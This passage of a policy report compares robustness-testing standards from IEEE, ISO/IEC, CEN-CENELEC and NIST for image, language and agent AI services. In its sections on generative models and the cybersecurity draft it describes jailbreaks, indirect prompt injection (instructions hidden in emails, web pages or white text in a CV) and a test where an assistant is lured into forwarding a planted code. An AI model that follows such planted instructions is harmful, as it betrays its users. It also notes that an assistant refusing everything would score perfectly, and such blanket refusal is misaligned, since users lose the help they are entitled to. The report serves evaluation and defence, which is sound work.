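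All these measures divide by the total number of pictures, including those the service got wrong before anyone altered them. A service whose accuracy drops from 95% to 78% in fog therefore gets the same robustness score as one whose accuracy drops from 80% to 78%, although the first lost far more. Readers can distinguish the two only by their clean accuracy, which Tekeste and colleagues want reported alongside the score.

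For query attacks, clause 5.4 also calls for the attack success rate and the average number of queries. It does not specify whether that average includes failed attempts. Suppose the limit is 1,000 queries per picture, and an attack succeeds on 3,000 of 10,000 pictures after 200 queries each. The average is 200 queries if the tester counts only the successes, but 760 if the tester includes the 7,000 failures at 1,000 queries each, which makes the service look much harder to attack.

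### When an answer counts as correct

Each score depends on deciding whether an answer was right. If a service returns one label, IEEE compares that label with the picture's true label. But many services return several labels with confidence scores, sometimes from more than one label set. When Mao and colleagues sent AWS Rekognition a picture of a baseball, it returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%.

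Clause 4.7.6.2 has a similar example. The true labels are "ball games" in a general set and "baseball" in a specific one. After a corruption, the service returns "ball games" at 60% and "running" at 40% from the first set, and "baseball" at 70% and "golfball" at 40% from the second. The parties can choose among three rules for each set:

- The label with the highest confidence must be right. Both sets pass.
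- One of the top *K* labels must be right. Both sets pass if *K* is 2, and they would still pass if the wrong label in each had come first.
- A label above an agreed confidence threshold must be right. At a threshold of 65%, "baseball" passes, but "ball games" fails because its confidence is only 60%.

The parties then decide whether the picture as a whole is correct, and can require either every set to pass or only an agreed number. With the 65% threshold, the same answer is wrong if every set must pass and right if one set is enough.

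In their tests, Mao and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 50% for Google and AWS and at 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. Google and AWS gave most of their labels high confidence, while Alibaba and Baidu gave many of theirs low confidence, so a single threshold would have treated the four services unequally.

For object detection, the tester applies the same rules to the position of each box, using intersection over union (IoU) in place of confidence. IoU is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and the prediction is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total. The IoU is 0.67, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.75.

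Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. The tester calculates the IoU for each class of interest and counts the picture as correct if the mean exceeds an agreed threshold. A picture can therefore pass despite a serious error in one class. If the IoU is 0.9 for road, 0.7 for vehicles and 0.3 for pedestrians, the mean is 0.63, and the picture passes at a threshold of 0.6 although the service has located the pedestrians badly.

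### What the standard fixes and what it leaves open

The binding parts of the standard set the order of the work and what the report must contain. Most settings that affect how hard a test is are decided by agreement.

| Matter | Clause | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Testing against both corruptions and attacks | 4.1 | Mandatory |
| A plan and a report with set contents | 4.6 | Mandatory |
| The metrics and their formulas | 4.7 | Recommended |
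| At least 10,000 clean pictures | 5.1 | Recommended |
| Choice of corruptions, styles and attacks | 5.2–5.4 | For tester and requester to agree |
| Severity of corruptions | 5.2 | Several levels recommended, values to agree |
| Perturbation bound | 5.4 | Recommended to set in advance, no value given |
| Query limit | 5.4 | Mandatory to set, no value given |
| Rule for a correct answer | 4.7.6 | To agree, with recommended options |
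| Pass mark | None | Absent |

IEEE describes the standard's scope as including robustness requirements, and clause 4.1 contains an apparent requirement that the service "shall demonstrate the ability to maintain its performance" against corruptions and attacks. The clause sets no minimum accuracy. A strict reader would count any loss of accuracy as a failure, so that in practice nearly every service would fail, while a provider reading it loosely could claim to have met the requirement with a robust accuracy of 40%. IEEE does not interpret its standards, so neither reading can be confirmed, and a careful supplier would claim only to have carried out the test.

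Even the worked example in Annex B leaves the test settings open. It lists an image classification service, the ImageNet picture collection, twenty corruptions and styles, and 24 attacks, but gives no severities, perturbation bound, query limit or results. It also omits all six attacks in Annex A that follow the border between labels, including Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. These are the attacks suited to a service that returns only a label.

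A few drafting errors add to the uncertainty. Clause 5.4 lists the corruption scores for adversarial tests, presumably in place of the adversarial scores. Annex A suggests altering brightness through the H channel of an image in HSV format, but H stands for hue, so following this advice would change the colours instead. The entries for Fast Adaptive Boundary and Fast Feature cite the same paper and describe the same idea. Experienced testers would notice these errors but might not all correct them the same way.

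### Why two reports may not be comparable

Two laboratories can both follow 3129, describe their work honestly and still reach very different scores for the same model because they chose different attacks. Wang and colleagues tested a Swin transformer, a common type of image classifier, with several attacks. BIM, which is in Annex A, fooled it on 15.7% of the pictures. GRA, which is not in the annex, fooled it on 70.9% of the same pictures, using the same substitute and perturbation bound. In the terms of 3129, the model's robustness was 84.3% in the first test and 29.1% in the second.

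Across all thirteen targets, GRA had an average success rate of 67.9%, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM, 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for BIM. Several other methods outside the annex also exceeded 50%. The newest attack paper in the standard's bibliography dates from 2021, and many of the others are several years older. Clause 4.3.1 mentions two ways to make attacks transfer better, transforming the input and combining several substitute models, but none of the annex's twelve transfer attacks is based on either.

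Parts of the query list have aged better. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) still describes Square Attack as state of the art among score-based methods. But the annex covers only part of the field. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a common test bed for researchers, includes 29 query attacks. Laboratories may use newer attacks under 3129 if the requester agrees, but a provider seeking a good score has no reason to ask for them.

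Changing the type of attack can also change how the services rank. In object classification, Mao and colleagues found that Aliyun resisted attacks meant to produce any wrong label better than attacks meant to produce a particular one, while the reverse was true of Baidu. They caution against using these results to compare the four platforms, because different classes, label mappings or thresholds could change the results.

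The service itself may change between two tests. Amazon has said that its image service continues to learn from new data, so the model may be different a month later even if the service has the same name. Clause 4.6 requires the report to identify the service but does not explicitly require a version number or the test dates.

Testers could settle on common settings if many of them used the standard and published their reports, but there is little public sign of this so far. The entry *IEEE 3129-2023* in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists no use cases. This is weak evidence, because the catalogue relies on users to report use cases and companies may keep their results private.

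### The case for flexibility

A single pass mark would be too strict for some image-recognition services and too lenient for others, because they do very different jobs. Snow matters for a car's camera but hardly at all for a warehouse scanner. A plant-identification app may need to handle blurred photographs, but few people are likely to try to fool it, whereas a face-recognition service at a border will probably face people who want to defeat it.

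Cost is another reason. Running the sixteen query attacks in Annex A on 10,000 pictures, with up to 1,000 queries per picture for each attack, could take 160 million calls to the service. If the service charged one dollar per thousand calls, that would cost $160,000, not counting any corruption tests. IEEE says in clause 5.2 that it does not expect testers to try every corruption it lists, and a small company could hardly afford to try every attack.

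A fixed list of attacks would also encourage providers to train their models against it and would become outdated before the committee could revise it. Under the current text, a demanding customer can ask for an attack published last month. The requirement to report all settings gives readers some protection, because a specialist can recognise a weak test from its perturbation bound and choice of attacks.

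These arguments justify letting testers go beyond a common core of tests, but they are less convincing as reasons for having no core. The committee could have fixed a small set of corruptions, severities and attacks for each type of service and let the parties add more. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 400 papers, including 15 standards, made a similar suggestion, calling for standardised certification procedures or effective benchmarks to allow fair comparisons.

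Until such a core exists, 3129 works best when one party controls the test plan. A provider can run the same test on each new version of its service to see whether robustness has improved. A buyer comparing three suppliers can write one plan that specifies the pictures, attacks, limits and rule for correct answers, and have one laboratory test all three services against it. Comparing reports that the suppliers commissioned separately would be much less informative, even if they all cited the standard.

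## What does IEEE offer for language services and generative models?

IEEE 3168-2024, the companion to 3129, covers natural language processing (NLP), software that reads or writes human language. Typical tasks are sorting reviews by sentiment, translating text and answering questions. According to IEEE SA, the Standards Board authorised the project on 13 May 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and approved the standard on 21 March 2024.

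IEEE sells the 29-page document, and only a summary of it is public. In that summary of IEEE's *Standard for Robustness Evaluation Test Methods for a Natural Language Processing Service* (2024), the subject is a machine-learning service that customers usually reach through an API. Developers, providers and users may all run the test, before release or after it. As in 3129, there are two groups of changes to the input:

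- Corruptions include accidental or random deletion, addition or repetition of characters or words.
- Adversarial attacks produce characters, words or sentences that cause the model to give an incorrect result.

IEEE adds that the standard sorts these changes into categories, specifies test cases for each, defines metrics and how to calculate them, and matches test methods to use cases. The summary contains no formulas, limit on the size of a change, or pass mark. The working group behind 3129 also wrote 3168, so the metrics in 3168 may be similar shares of correct answers, but confirming this requires the paid text. A correction sheet issued in September 2024 adds the names of fifteen contributors and does not change the method (IEEE, 2024).

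### One hotel review in five versions

A sentiment classifier receives a review and returns "positive" or "negative". Suppose a tester takes the positive review "I would now recommend this hotel" and sends the classifier five altered versions. Edit distance, the usual measure of how far apart two texts are, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other.

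| Altered review | Change | Edit distance | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would now recomend this hotel. | Deleted character | 1 | Positive |
| I would now now recommend this hotel. | Repeated word | 4 | Positive |
| I would not recommend this hotel. | Replaced character | 1 | Negative |
| I would now consider this hotel. | Replaced word | 8 | Open to dispute |
| I would now recommend this hotel. We stayed three nights. | Added sentence | 24 | Positive |

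A one-character limit on changes allows the third version of the review, which turns a recommendation into a warning, but excludes the fifth, which leaves the opinion unchanged. Testers can usually avoid this problem with pictures. If no pixel value changes by more than 4 out of 255, a stop sign is still a stop sign, so the tester can keep the original label for every altered copy without checking them again. The original label is wrong for the third version of the review, so a tester who kept it would record an error when a service correctly answered "negative".

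IEEE describes the input space of language models as discrete. The fast gradient sign method nudges pixel values slightly up or down, for example from 100 to 101. It has no direct counterpart for letters, because there are no small steps between words such as "now" and "not".

Language models turn words into lists of numbers, so a tester could measure the distance between those lists instead. This helps with synonyms but is unreliable for opposites, because "good" and "bad" occur in much the same sentences and a model trained on them may place the two words close together.

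### Deciding what a changed sentence means

Before counting errors, the tester therefore needs a way to decide whether each altered sentence still has the same meaning. People can judge this, but they are slow and will disagree about cases such as "I would now consider this hotel". A second language model is faster, but its mistakes affect the score, and an attack that causes errors in the service may also cause errors in the second model.

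The choice can move the result by several percentage points. Suppose a service classifies 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attack then changes its answer on 300 of them. Readers find that the attack reversed the sentiment of 120 of those 300, so the service's new answers for them are right. They also find that the attack reversed the sentiment of 50 of the other 700, so the service's unchanged answers for those 50 are now wrong.

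| How the tester treats reversed reviews | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original labels | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Removes the 120 among the changed answers | 700 / 880 | 79.5% |
| Removes all 170 | 650 / 830 | 78.3% |
| Gives all 170 their new label | (650 + 120) / 1,000 | 77% |

The second treatment saves work because the readers have to check only 300 reviews, but it ignores 50 errors and gives the highest score. It also favours a service that gives little weight to small words and answers "positive" whether the guest wrote "now" or "not".

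IEEE's summary does not show which treatment, if any, 3168 prescribes. Someone comparing two reports under the standard would want to know who judged the meaning, how often the judges disagreed, and whether they also checked the attacks that seemed to fail.

### When there is no single correct answer

A generative model writes new text instead of choosing from a list of labels. IEEE partly allows for this in its summary, which calls the output space of language models "almost infinite in some tasks". The corruptions in 3168 are easy to apply to these models, since a tester can misspell a question to a chatbot as easily as a hotel review. Scoring the answers is harder, because a task such as summarising a contract has thousands of acceptable answers, and the tester cannot compare the output with one true label.

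One remedy is to split the task into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the summary gives the right termination date. These produce the ones and zeros from which IEEE 3129 builds its scores, but they ignore anything the checks don't cover. Another remedy is to have a person or a second model grade the whole answer, which raises the same difficulty as judging the altered reviews.

Generative models also tend to vary their answers, because the software usually picks each next word partly at random. Testing each question only once can be misleading. If a request produces a forbidden answer 2% of the time, a tester who sends it once will probably see nothing wrong. An attacker who sends it 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, of getting the forbidden answer at least once, if the attempts are independent. The number of attempts belongs in the threat model of such a test, much as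 the query limit does in 3129.

Correctness may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a test that grades only whether the answer is correct would give full marks to an assistant that also leaks private data. A shop's assistant could answer a question about delivery times correctly and add another customer's address. An assistant with access to email could summarize a message well and then forward the whole mailbox to a stranger.

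### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues defines two kinds of attack that aim to cause these harms. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt intended to get round the restrictions on the model's output, for example to obtain instructions it would normally refuse to give. Prompt injection exploits the way applications join text from different sources into one input. The application's designer writes trusted instructions, the software adds untrusted text to them, and the model may follow instructions in the untrusted text.

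In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, document or email that the model later reads on behalf of somebody else. This makes the application's user the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

A perturbation bound does not suit either attack, because it assumes that the attacker starts from a legitimate input and must stay close to it. Someone attempting a jailbreak can write anything, at any length. The threat model has to specify instead which texts the attacker controls, how many attempts they get, whether they know the application's instructions, and what counts as success.

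Success is often easier to define for injection than for a jailbreak. To test an assistant that summarises email, a tester might plant a secret code in the mailbox and prepare 200 messages, each containing an instruction to send the code to an outside address. If the code arrives 14 times, the attack success rate is 7%, and no one has to interpret any text. A jailbreak test needs a written policy on what the model must not produce and a judge to decide whether a vague or half-useful answer breaks it.

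An assistant that refuses every request would get a perfect score on either test, so the tester also has to measure how well the assistant handles ordinary messages.

A laboratory could build such tests from the adversarial sentences in 3168, but IEEE mentions neither attack in its public summary. There, IEEE defines adversarial attacks as those that cause an incorrect result, which covers a disclosure or a forwarded mailbox only if the tester reads "incorrect" broadly.

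### Documents for generative models

No other IEEE document on language or generative models, published or in progress, has a public description that specifies a test of resistance to attack, though several cover related subjects. The statuses below come from the IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee (C/AISC)* page in October 2026, except for 3128, which IEEE has published.

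| Number | Type | Subject | Status | Nearest point to an attack test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 3128 | Recommended practice | Capabilities of dialogue systems | Published March 2025 | None in the abstract |
| P7018 | Standard | Security and trustworthiness of generative pretrained models | Draft development | Security risks and privacy leaks |
| P3419 | Standard | Evaluation of large language models | Draft development | "Safety" as one of four principles |
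| P3395 | Standard | Safeguards and controls for AI models | Draft development | Malicious use as one of the risks |
| P3396 | Recommended practice | Defining and evaluating AI risk, safety, trustworthiness and responsibility | Draft development | Evaluation of AI safety in general |

The draft standard P7018 is the closest match by subject. IEEE SA describes it as a framework for mitigating security risks and privacy leaks in the development, deployment and use of generative models, with requirements and evaluation metrics. The example metrics are transparency, interpretability and explainability, but a model could do well on all three and still follow an instruction hidden in an email. The draft may contain attack tests that the scope doesn't mention, but nobody outside the project can rely on them until IEEE publishes it.

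P3419, IEEE SA's *Standard for Large Language Model Evaluation*, is broader. Its framework links capabilities to tasks and tasks to metrics, under the principles of "versatility, intelligence, efficiency, and safety". The scope does not specify whether safety covers jailbreaks or only harmful answers to ordinary users.

P3395 covers risks that include malicious use, an AI race and "rogue AI's", and is meant to provide a strategy for reducing them (IEEE SA's *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*). Marina Cortês, who chairs its working group, is the first author of a white paper meant to inform the standard, *AI Horizon Scanning, White Paper p3395, IEEE-SA. Part I*. Cortês, Liddle and colleagues (2024) present the paper as the first of a series on the opportunities and risks of generative AI. P3396 takes a principles-based approach to risk, and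 as a recommended practice it would not bind anyone by itself.

The Standards Board authorised P7018 in June 2023, and P3419 and P3395 that September. All three would have until December 2027 before they need an extension, by the same convention that probably gives P3157 until December 2026.

IEEE 3128, IEEE SA's *Recommended Practice for the Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Dialogue System Capabilities* (2025), is finished. It grades chatbots and similar systems on cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence and system completeness. Each has five levels, L1 to L5, and every level has a checklist of performance criteria. A high level describes what a chatbot can do for a cooperative user and is not a security rating. The scope of IEEE 3378, according to IEEE's *Standard for Framework and Process for Large-Scale Deep Learning Model Evaluation* (2026), covers a reference architecture,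 general requirements for functions and performance, and an evaluation framework, but does not mention attacks.

### Projects on agents

An AI agent uses a model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, such as searching a database or sending a payment. Prompt injection is more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot, because a planted sentence can make the agent act. IEEE has opened many projects on agents since late 2025, most of them about architecture, interfaces or a particular industry.

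P3777, on benchmarks for agents, is the most likely place for a robustness test. It has until December 2029, according to the December 2025 decisions in IEEE SA's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations* (2025). The scope covers performance metrics, evaluation protocols and reporting requirements, and lists robustness among the dimensions that a benchmark "may include". It also favours objective, binary measures wherever possible, which would suit an injection test, since the agent either sends the planted code or does not. The scope does not specify whether robustness refers to deliberate attacks, faulty tools or misspelt requests.

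Other agent projects contain security controls, which are useful but do not measure how often an attack succeeds:

- P3394, an interface between language-model agents, other software and people, includes authentication and authorisation for plugins. These limit who may connect. An authorised plugin can still fetch a web page with instructions hidden in it. IEEE is forming the balloting group.
- P3931, on how agents describe themselves in a registry and find one another, is to include ways to detect malicious descriptions, and test suites for conformance. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Approvals* (2026) list it among the new projects of 26 March.
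- P3709 sets out a framework and technical requirements for commercial agentic AI. Its two-sentence scope mentions no attacks.

Two projects from a different committee, on the social implications of technology, deal more directly with failures in use. P7022 concerns generative and agentic systems in companies. IEEE SA's *Standard for Requirements and Evaluation Criteria* defines failures such as unsupported claims and inappropriate tool use, and requires measuring how often each occurs in each class of task. It also calls for versioned evaluation sets and logs that trace an action back to a prompt. A tester could add injected messages to those sets and use the logs to see which message triggered an action. The scope does not require such tests and leaves out controls on multi-step autonomous planning.

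IEEE SA's P3953, *Standard for Safety, Reliability, and Explainable Deployment of User-Facing Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, covers chatbots and other conversational applications for the public. Its scope expressly excludes users who intend to commit crimes with the model, such as cyberattacks or making weapons, which rules out many of the jailbreaks that worry developers most. The exclusion does not extend to indirect injection, where the user means no harm, but the scope does not mention indirect injection either.

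P3157, the project on vulnerability tests for computer vision, is on RevCom's agenda for 21 October 2026, so its committee has submitted a text for approval. The project's rules for when to stop testing might also be useful for language models, where the number of possible prompts makes that decision harder.

P8000.1 has the most direct link to certification. It would give an AI system seven scores, including one for "Technical Robustness & Safety", and IEEE intends the method to be the basis for a rating service and a certification programme. The working group approved its first draft on 22 April 2026. The public description does not show whether the robustness score would come from a tester's attacks or from the developer's documents.

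## What do other standards bodies ask for?

IEEE 3129 describes a test but has no pass mark. ISO and IEC began publishing on the subject two years earlier, in their 24029 series on neural networks, and also leave the pass mark to others. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and electrical subjects, are drafting standards to support the EU AI Act, so their documents could gain legal effect. NIST and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, deal mainly with attackers.

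### Three ways to assess a neural network

The first part of the series, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, is a technical report that provides background and contains no requirements, so nobody can conform to it. ISO/IEC (2021) define robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances", which includes fog, attacks and hardware failure. They sort assessment methods into three groups.

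| Method | What the assessor does | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Runs the network on chosen data and calculates a score | Does the error rate stay below the target? |
| Formal | Proves a property mathematically for a whole range of inputs | Does the system always stay within its safety limits? |
| Empirical | Runs field trials and asks experts to judge the results | How well does the system hold up in the scenarios tried? |

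IEEE 3129 is a statistical method in this scheme. Another tester with the same data can reproduce a statistical result, but may not be able to reproduce an empirical one because it involves personal judgment. ISO/IEC therefore consider both types of method usually necessary. They add that each current method gives only a partial indication of robustness.

The report also sets out a workflow: state the goals and metrics, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system met the goals. If it did not, the assessor returns to an earlier step and may add goals or change the metrics. This makes sense during development, when a failed test may show that the plan was poor. In certification, it would let a supplier whose system failed in fog choose an easier metric and try again, so a certification body would have to fix the goals and metrics before the first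 test.

ISO/IEC describe the errors that adversarial examples cause as built into deep neural networks and not simple to fix. Known defences help only to a certain degree. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1* (2023), has the same text.

The second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, is a full international standard on formal methods. Its introduction sets out three steps (ISO/IEC (2023)). The developer describes the network as a mathematical function, then states a requirement mathematically, for example that changing any one pixel of a certain picture never changes the label "car". A program then checks the requirement and returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. Here, a counterexample would be an altered picture that gets a different label. If the program reaches no conclusion, the requirement may still hold.

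The first step requires access to the network's internals, so a laboratory that can only send pictures through an API, as in IEEE 3129, cannot use this standard without the provider's help. ISO/IEC also acknowledge that formal methods can be hard to apply to large networks.

### A pass mark that the developer chooses

Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. Voting on ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 closed on 28 April 2026, and the catalogue still listed it at that stage in June. The December 2025 draft comes closer to setting a pass mark than the other two parts, because it requires the organisation to set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing (ISO/IEC, 2025). A network counts as robust in a given respect if its result is better than the threshold.

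One of the measures is the drop in performance between normal and difficult conditions. Unlike the scores in IEEE 3129, it distinguishes a service that falls from 95% to 78% in fog from one that falls from 80% to 78%. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the second would pass the ISO/IEC test. But a service that is right half the time in both fog and sunshine would also pass, so a buyer would need to set a minimum accuracy as well as a maximum drop.

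ISO/IEC give no figures for the thresholds. If two developers with identical networks both measured a drop of 12 points, one with a limit of 15 could call its network robust, but one with a limit of 10 could not. A developer who sets no threshold at the start of a project must set one during development, taking the network's baseline performance into account. By then, the developer may already have a good idea of what the network can do.

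In other respects the draft asks for more than 3129:

- The tester has to try meaningful combinations of perturbations, such as fog with motion blur, as well as each one alone.
- After deployment, the organisation has to collect fresh data regularly and test against the same thresholds.
- If the developer adapts the network to new hardware, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, the developer should check that it still meets them.

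Attacks get much less space. The clause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long. It suggests calculating the error rate under a fixed maximum perturbation and names the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as possible attacks. It sets no value for the maximum and no rule for how hard the tester should try.

Another clause covers methods that estimate the probability of failure. In the simplest version, a tester who tries 3,000 random perturbations and sees no failure can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 such perturbations causes an error. That would be useful evidence of robustness to random noise, though not to an attacker.

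### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life.

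The EU AI Act uses "robustness" differently from most machine-learning researchers. Article 15(4), on robustness, concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which backup and fail-safe plans may help address. Article 15(5) covers deliberate manipulation under cybersecurity, and calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A research paper on "robustness" may therefore be evidence for Article 15(5) but not for Article 15(4). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) sets out to bridge this gap between legal and technical terms.

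Article 15 specifies no numerical threshold, perturbation bound or list of tests. It asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under Article 13, the provider must state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which it tested the system. A customer can therefore learn what level the provider claims, but needs another source to judge whether that level is appropriate.

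### How a standard gains legal effect

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them, reviews the finished text and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal (European Commission's *General FAQ*). A high-risk system that conforms to all or part of a cited standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements which that text covers. The Commission's formal request for the AI Act standards limits the presumption in this way, so conformity with a standard on logging would not create a presumption that a system meets the requirements on adversarial examples.

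An IEEE standard cannot gain this effect by itself, because EU law recognises only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as European standards bodies. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, develops the European standards for the AI Act. Its remit includes considering standards from other organisations for adoption (Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026)), so it could in principle turn the text of IEEE 3129 into a European standard. The Commission would still have to cite the result. JTC 21 could also make 3129 binding by listing it among the normative references of a harmonised standard, but neither of the two drafts closest to the subject does so. The cybersecurity draft has no normative references, and the computer vision draft has only one, an ISO/IEC document on measuring classification performance.

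A provider may still use IEEE 3129, because harmonised standards are voluntary. It could include a 3129 test report in the technical documentation as evidence for Article 15. It would then have to argue that the attacks and settings it chose, and the results it got, show an appropriate level of robustness, and an authority could disagree.

In a case about the AI standards, the European Ombudsman records that a complainant asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of expertise in JTC 21. These questions resemble the doubts about the narrow membership behind 3129, but the consequences would be more serious for a harmonised standard if the doubts proved right.

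The first standard to support the EU AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists 14 October 2026 as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard (*CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so a company could follow every clause and still sell a classifier that fails under a simple attack.

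### The cybersecurity draft

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* is the draft that deals with attackers. On 7 May 2026, JTC 21 submitted it to enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. It supports Article 15(5) of the Act and has the same five kinds of measure: prevention, detection, response, resolution and control.

Suppose an applicant hides white text on the white background of a CV to improve the score that a screening system gives it. A provider might answer with these measures:

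- **Prevent:** remove invisible text before the model reads the file.
- **Detect:** compare the text that the model receives with the text that appears on the page.
- **Respond:** stop the automatic scoring and pass the CV to a recruiter.
- **Resolve:** repair the filter and score the affected applications again.
- **Control:** never let the score alone decide who gets an interview.

Only the first affects whether the attack changes the model's answer. IEEE 3129 would count every wrong answer as a failure, even if a recruiter caught it a minute later. The European approach gives the provider credit for the rest of the system, which is fairer when the product is well designed but harder to express as one score.

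CEN-CENELEC's draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Patterned glasses are not a small change, but they would come under the wider term "model evasion", which covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on specific inputs. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately. The white text in the CV is an indirect injection if it is an instruction to the model.

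The draft has clauses on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, stating what the attacker is assumed to know, and repeating tests at certain points in the system's life. The free sample ends before these clauses, but the table of contents shows that "Acceptance criteria" starts on page 39, which it shares with two other kinds of testing and the start of the next chapter. That leaves little room for numerical pass marks to suit a CV filter, a medical scanner and a credit model, so providers probably have to set their own criteria. However, CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and the full text may be stricter than its layout suggests.

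Part of that decision may fall to another standard, prEN 18228, which covers the provider's general risk management system. The cybersecurity draft has no such system of its own and feeds its findings into the general one. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), JTC 21 finished a draft of prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission ahead of the public enquiry.

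The introduction to prEN 18282 states that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that the standard's measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. A provider may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another if it can justify the choice in its documentation. This flexibility is hard to avoid while defences are immature, but two conforming products may have very different protection as a result.

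### Measuring computer vision

CEN's *prEN 18281* covers the accuracy of computer vision systems and went to enquiry on 19 March 2026. It defines 39 metrics, including the intersection over union from IEEE 3129, and matches them to tasks such as detecting objects, segmenting images and tracking movement. For each metric, the draft specifies what the tester must report so that others can reproduce the figure.

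IEEE 3129 and CEN's draft, prEN 18281, could work well together. IEEE 3129 provides corruptions and attacks but lets the parties agree on when an answer is correct. The CEN draft is more precise about this. In object detection, for example, it sets out how to match each predicted box with a true one before counting errors. A laboratory could degrade the pictures as in IEEE 3129 and score the answers as in prEN 18281, which would remove one reason why two reports disagree.

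The metrics in CEN's draft measure a system at one time and under defined conditions. CEN warns that they do not guarantee stable performance at other times or under other conditions, and it does not present them as a test of robustness. For robustness, the draft refers readers to prEN 18229-2.

### The robustness draft under a new number

That reference is out of date. Part 2 of the 18229 series covered accuracy and robustness when national bodies commented on it. The Serbian standards institute's comment period ended on 6 January 2026 (ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025)). By July, Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's site on standards, listed Part 2 as "Transparency" and Part 3 as "Human oversight", and listed no part on robustness.

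Robustness now has its own part, 18229-5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, gives a start date of 4 August 2026 but no stage or draft text. DIN opened its project for Part 4, on accuracy, the same day. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, but the abstract below it describes transparency. Anyone buying prEN 18229-2 for its robustness requirements should check the contents first.

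The earlier draft had a wide following. In a guide on robustness, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes it as the main technical reference under development. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA intends to update it as the standards progress.

The new part could still be too general to settle what a test should contain. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises the planned European standards as a group for this. It treats robustness as dependent on which aspect of performance should stay stable, against which perturbations, and in which environment. The Commission recognised in its request that providers need at least a range of technical options to choose from, but the planned standards covered all sectors at once and did not yet offer that detail. The paper proposes several layers of standards that build in the context, so that a common framework could sit above more specific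 tests for, say, medical images or speech. IEEE 3129 would fit into a lower layer for images, although it too leaves the severities and bounds open.

### The timetable

Late standards have already helped delay parts of the EU AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the slow preparation of standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

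In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work. They set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026, asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and agreed to skip the formal vote on a draft if its enquiry went well (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). The catalogue dates are already later than the target, with 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard and 3 March 2027 for the computer vision standard.

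Part 5 has the tightest schedule. The cybersecurity draft is scheduled to take about eight months from enquiry to publication, and EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard about three months after adoption. At that pace, the robustness draft would have to reach enquiry by the end of 2026 to give a presumption of conformity by 2 December 2027. JTC 21 would have under five months to write the text, though it can reuse the old one. If the standard is late, the robustness requirement will still apply, and providers will have to show they meet it without a harmonised standard.

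### What NIST concludes about defences

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST AI 100-2e2025) describes attackers more fully than any of the standards above. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a model's life at which they occur. It has no pass mark or test procedure, but it assesses what defences can achieve.

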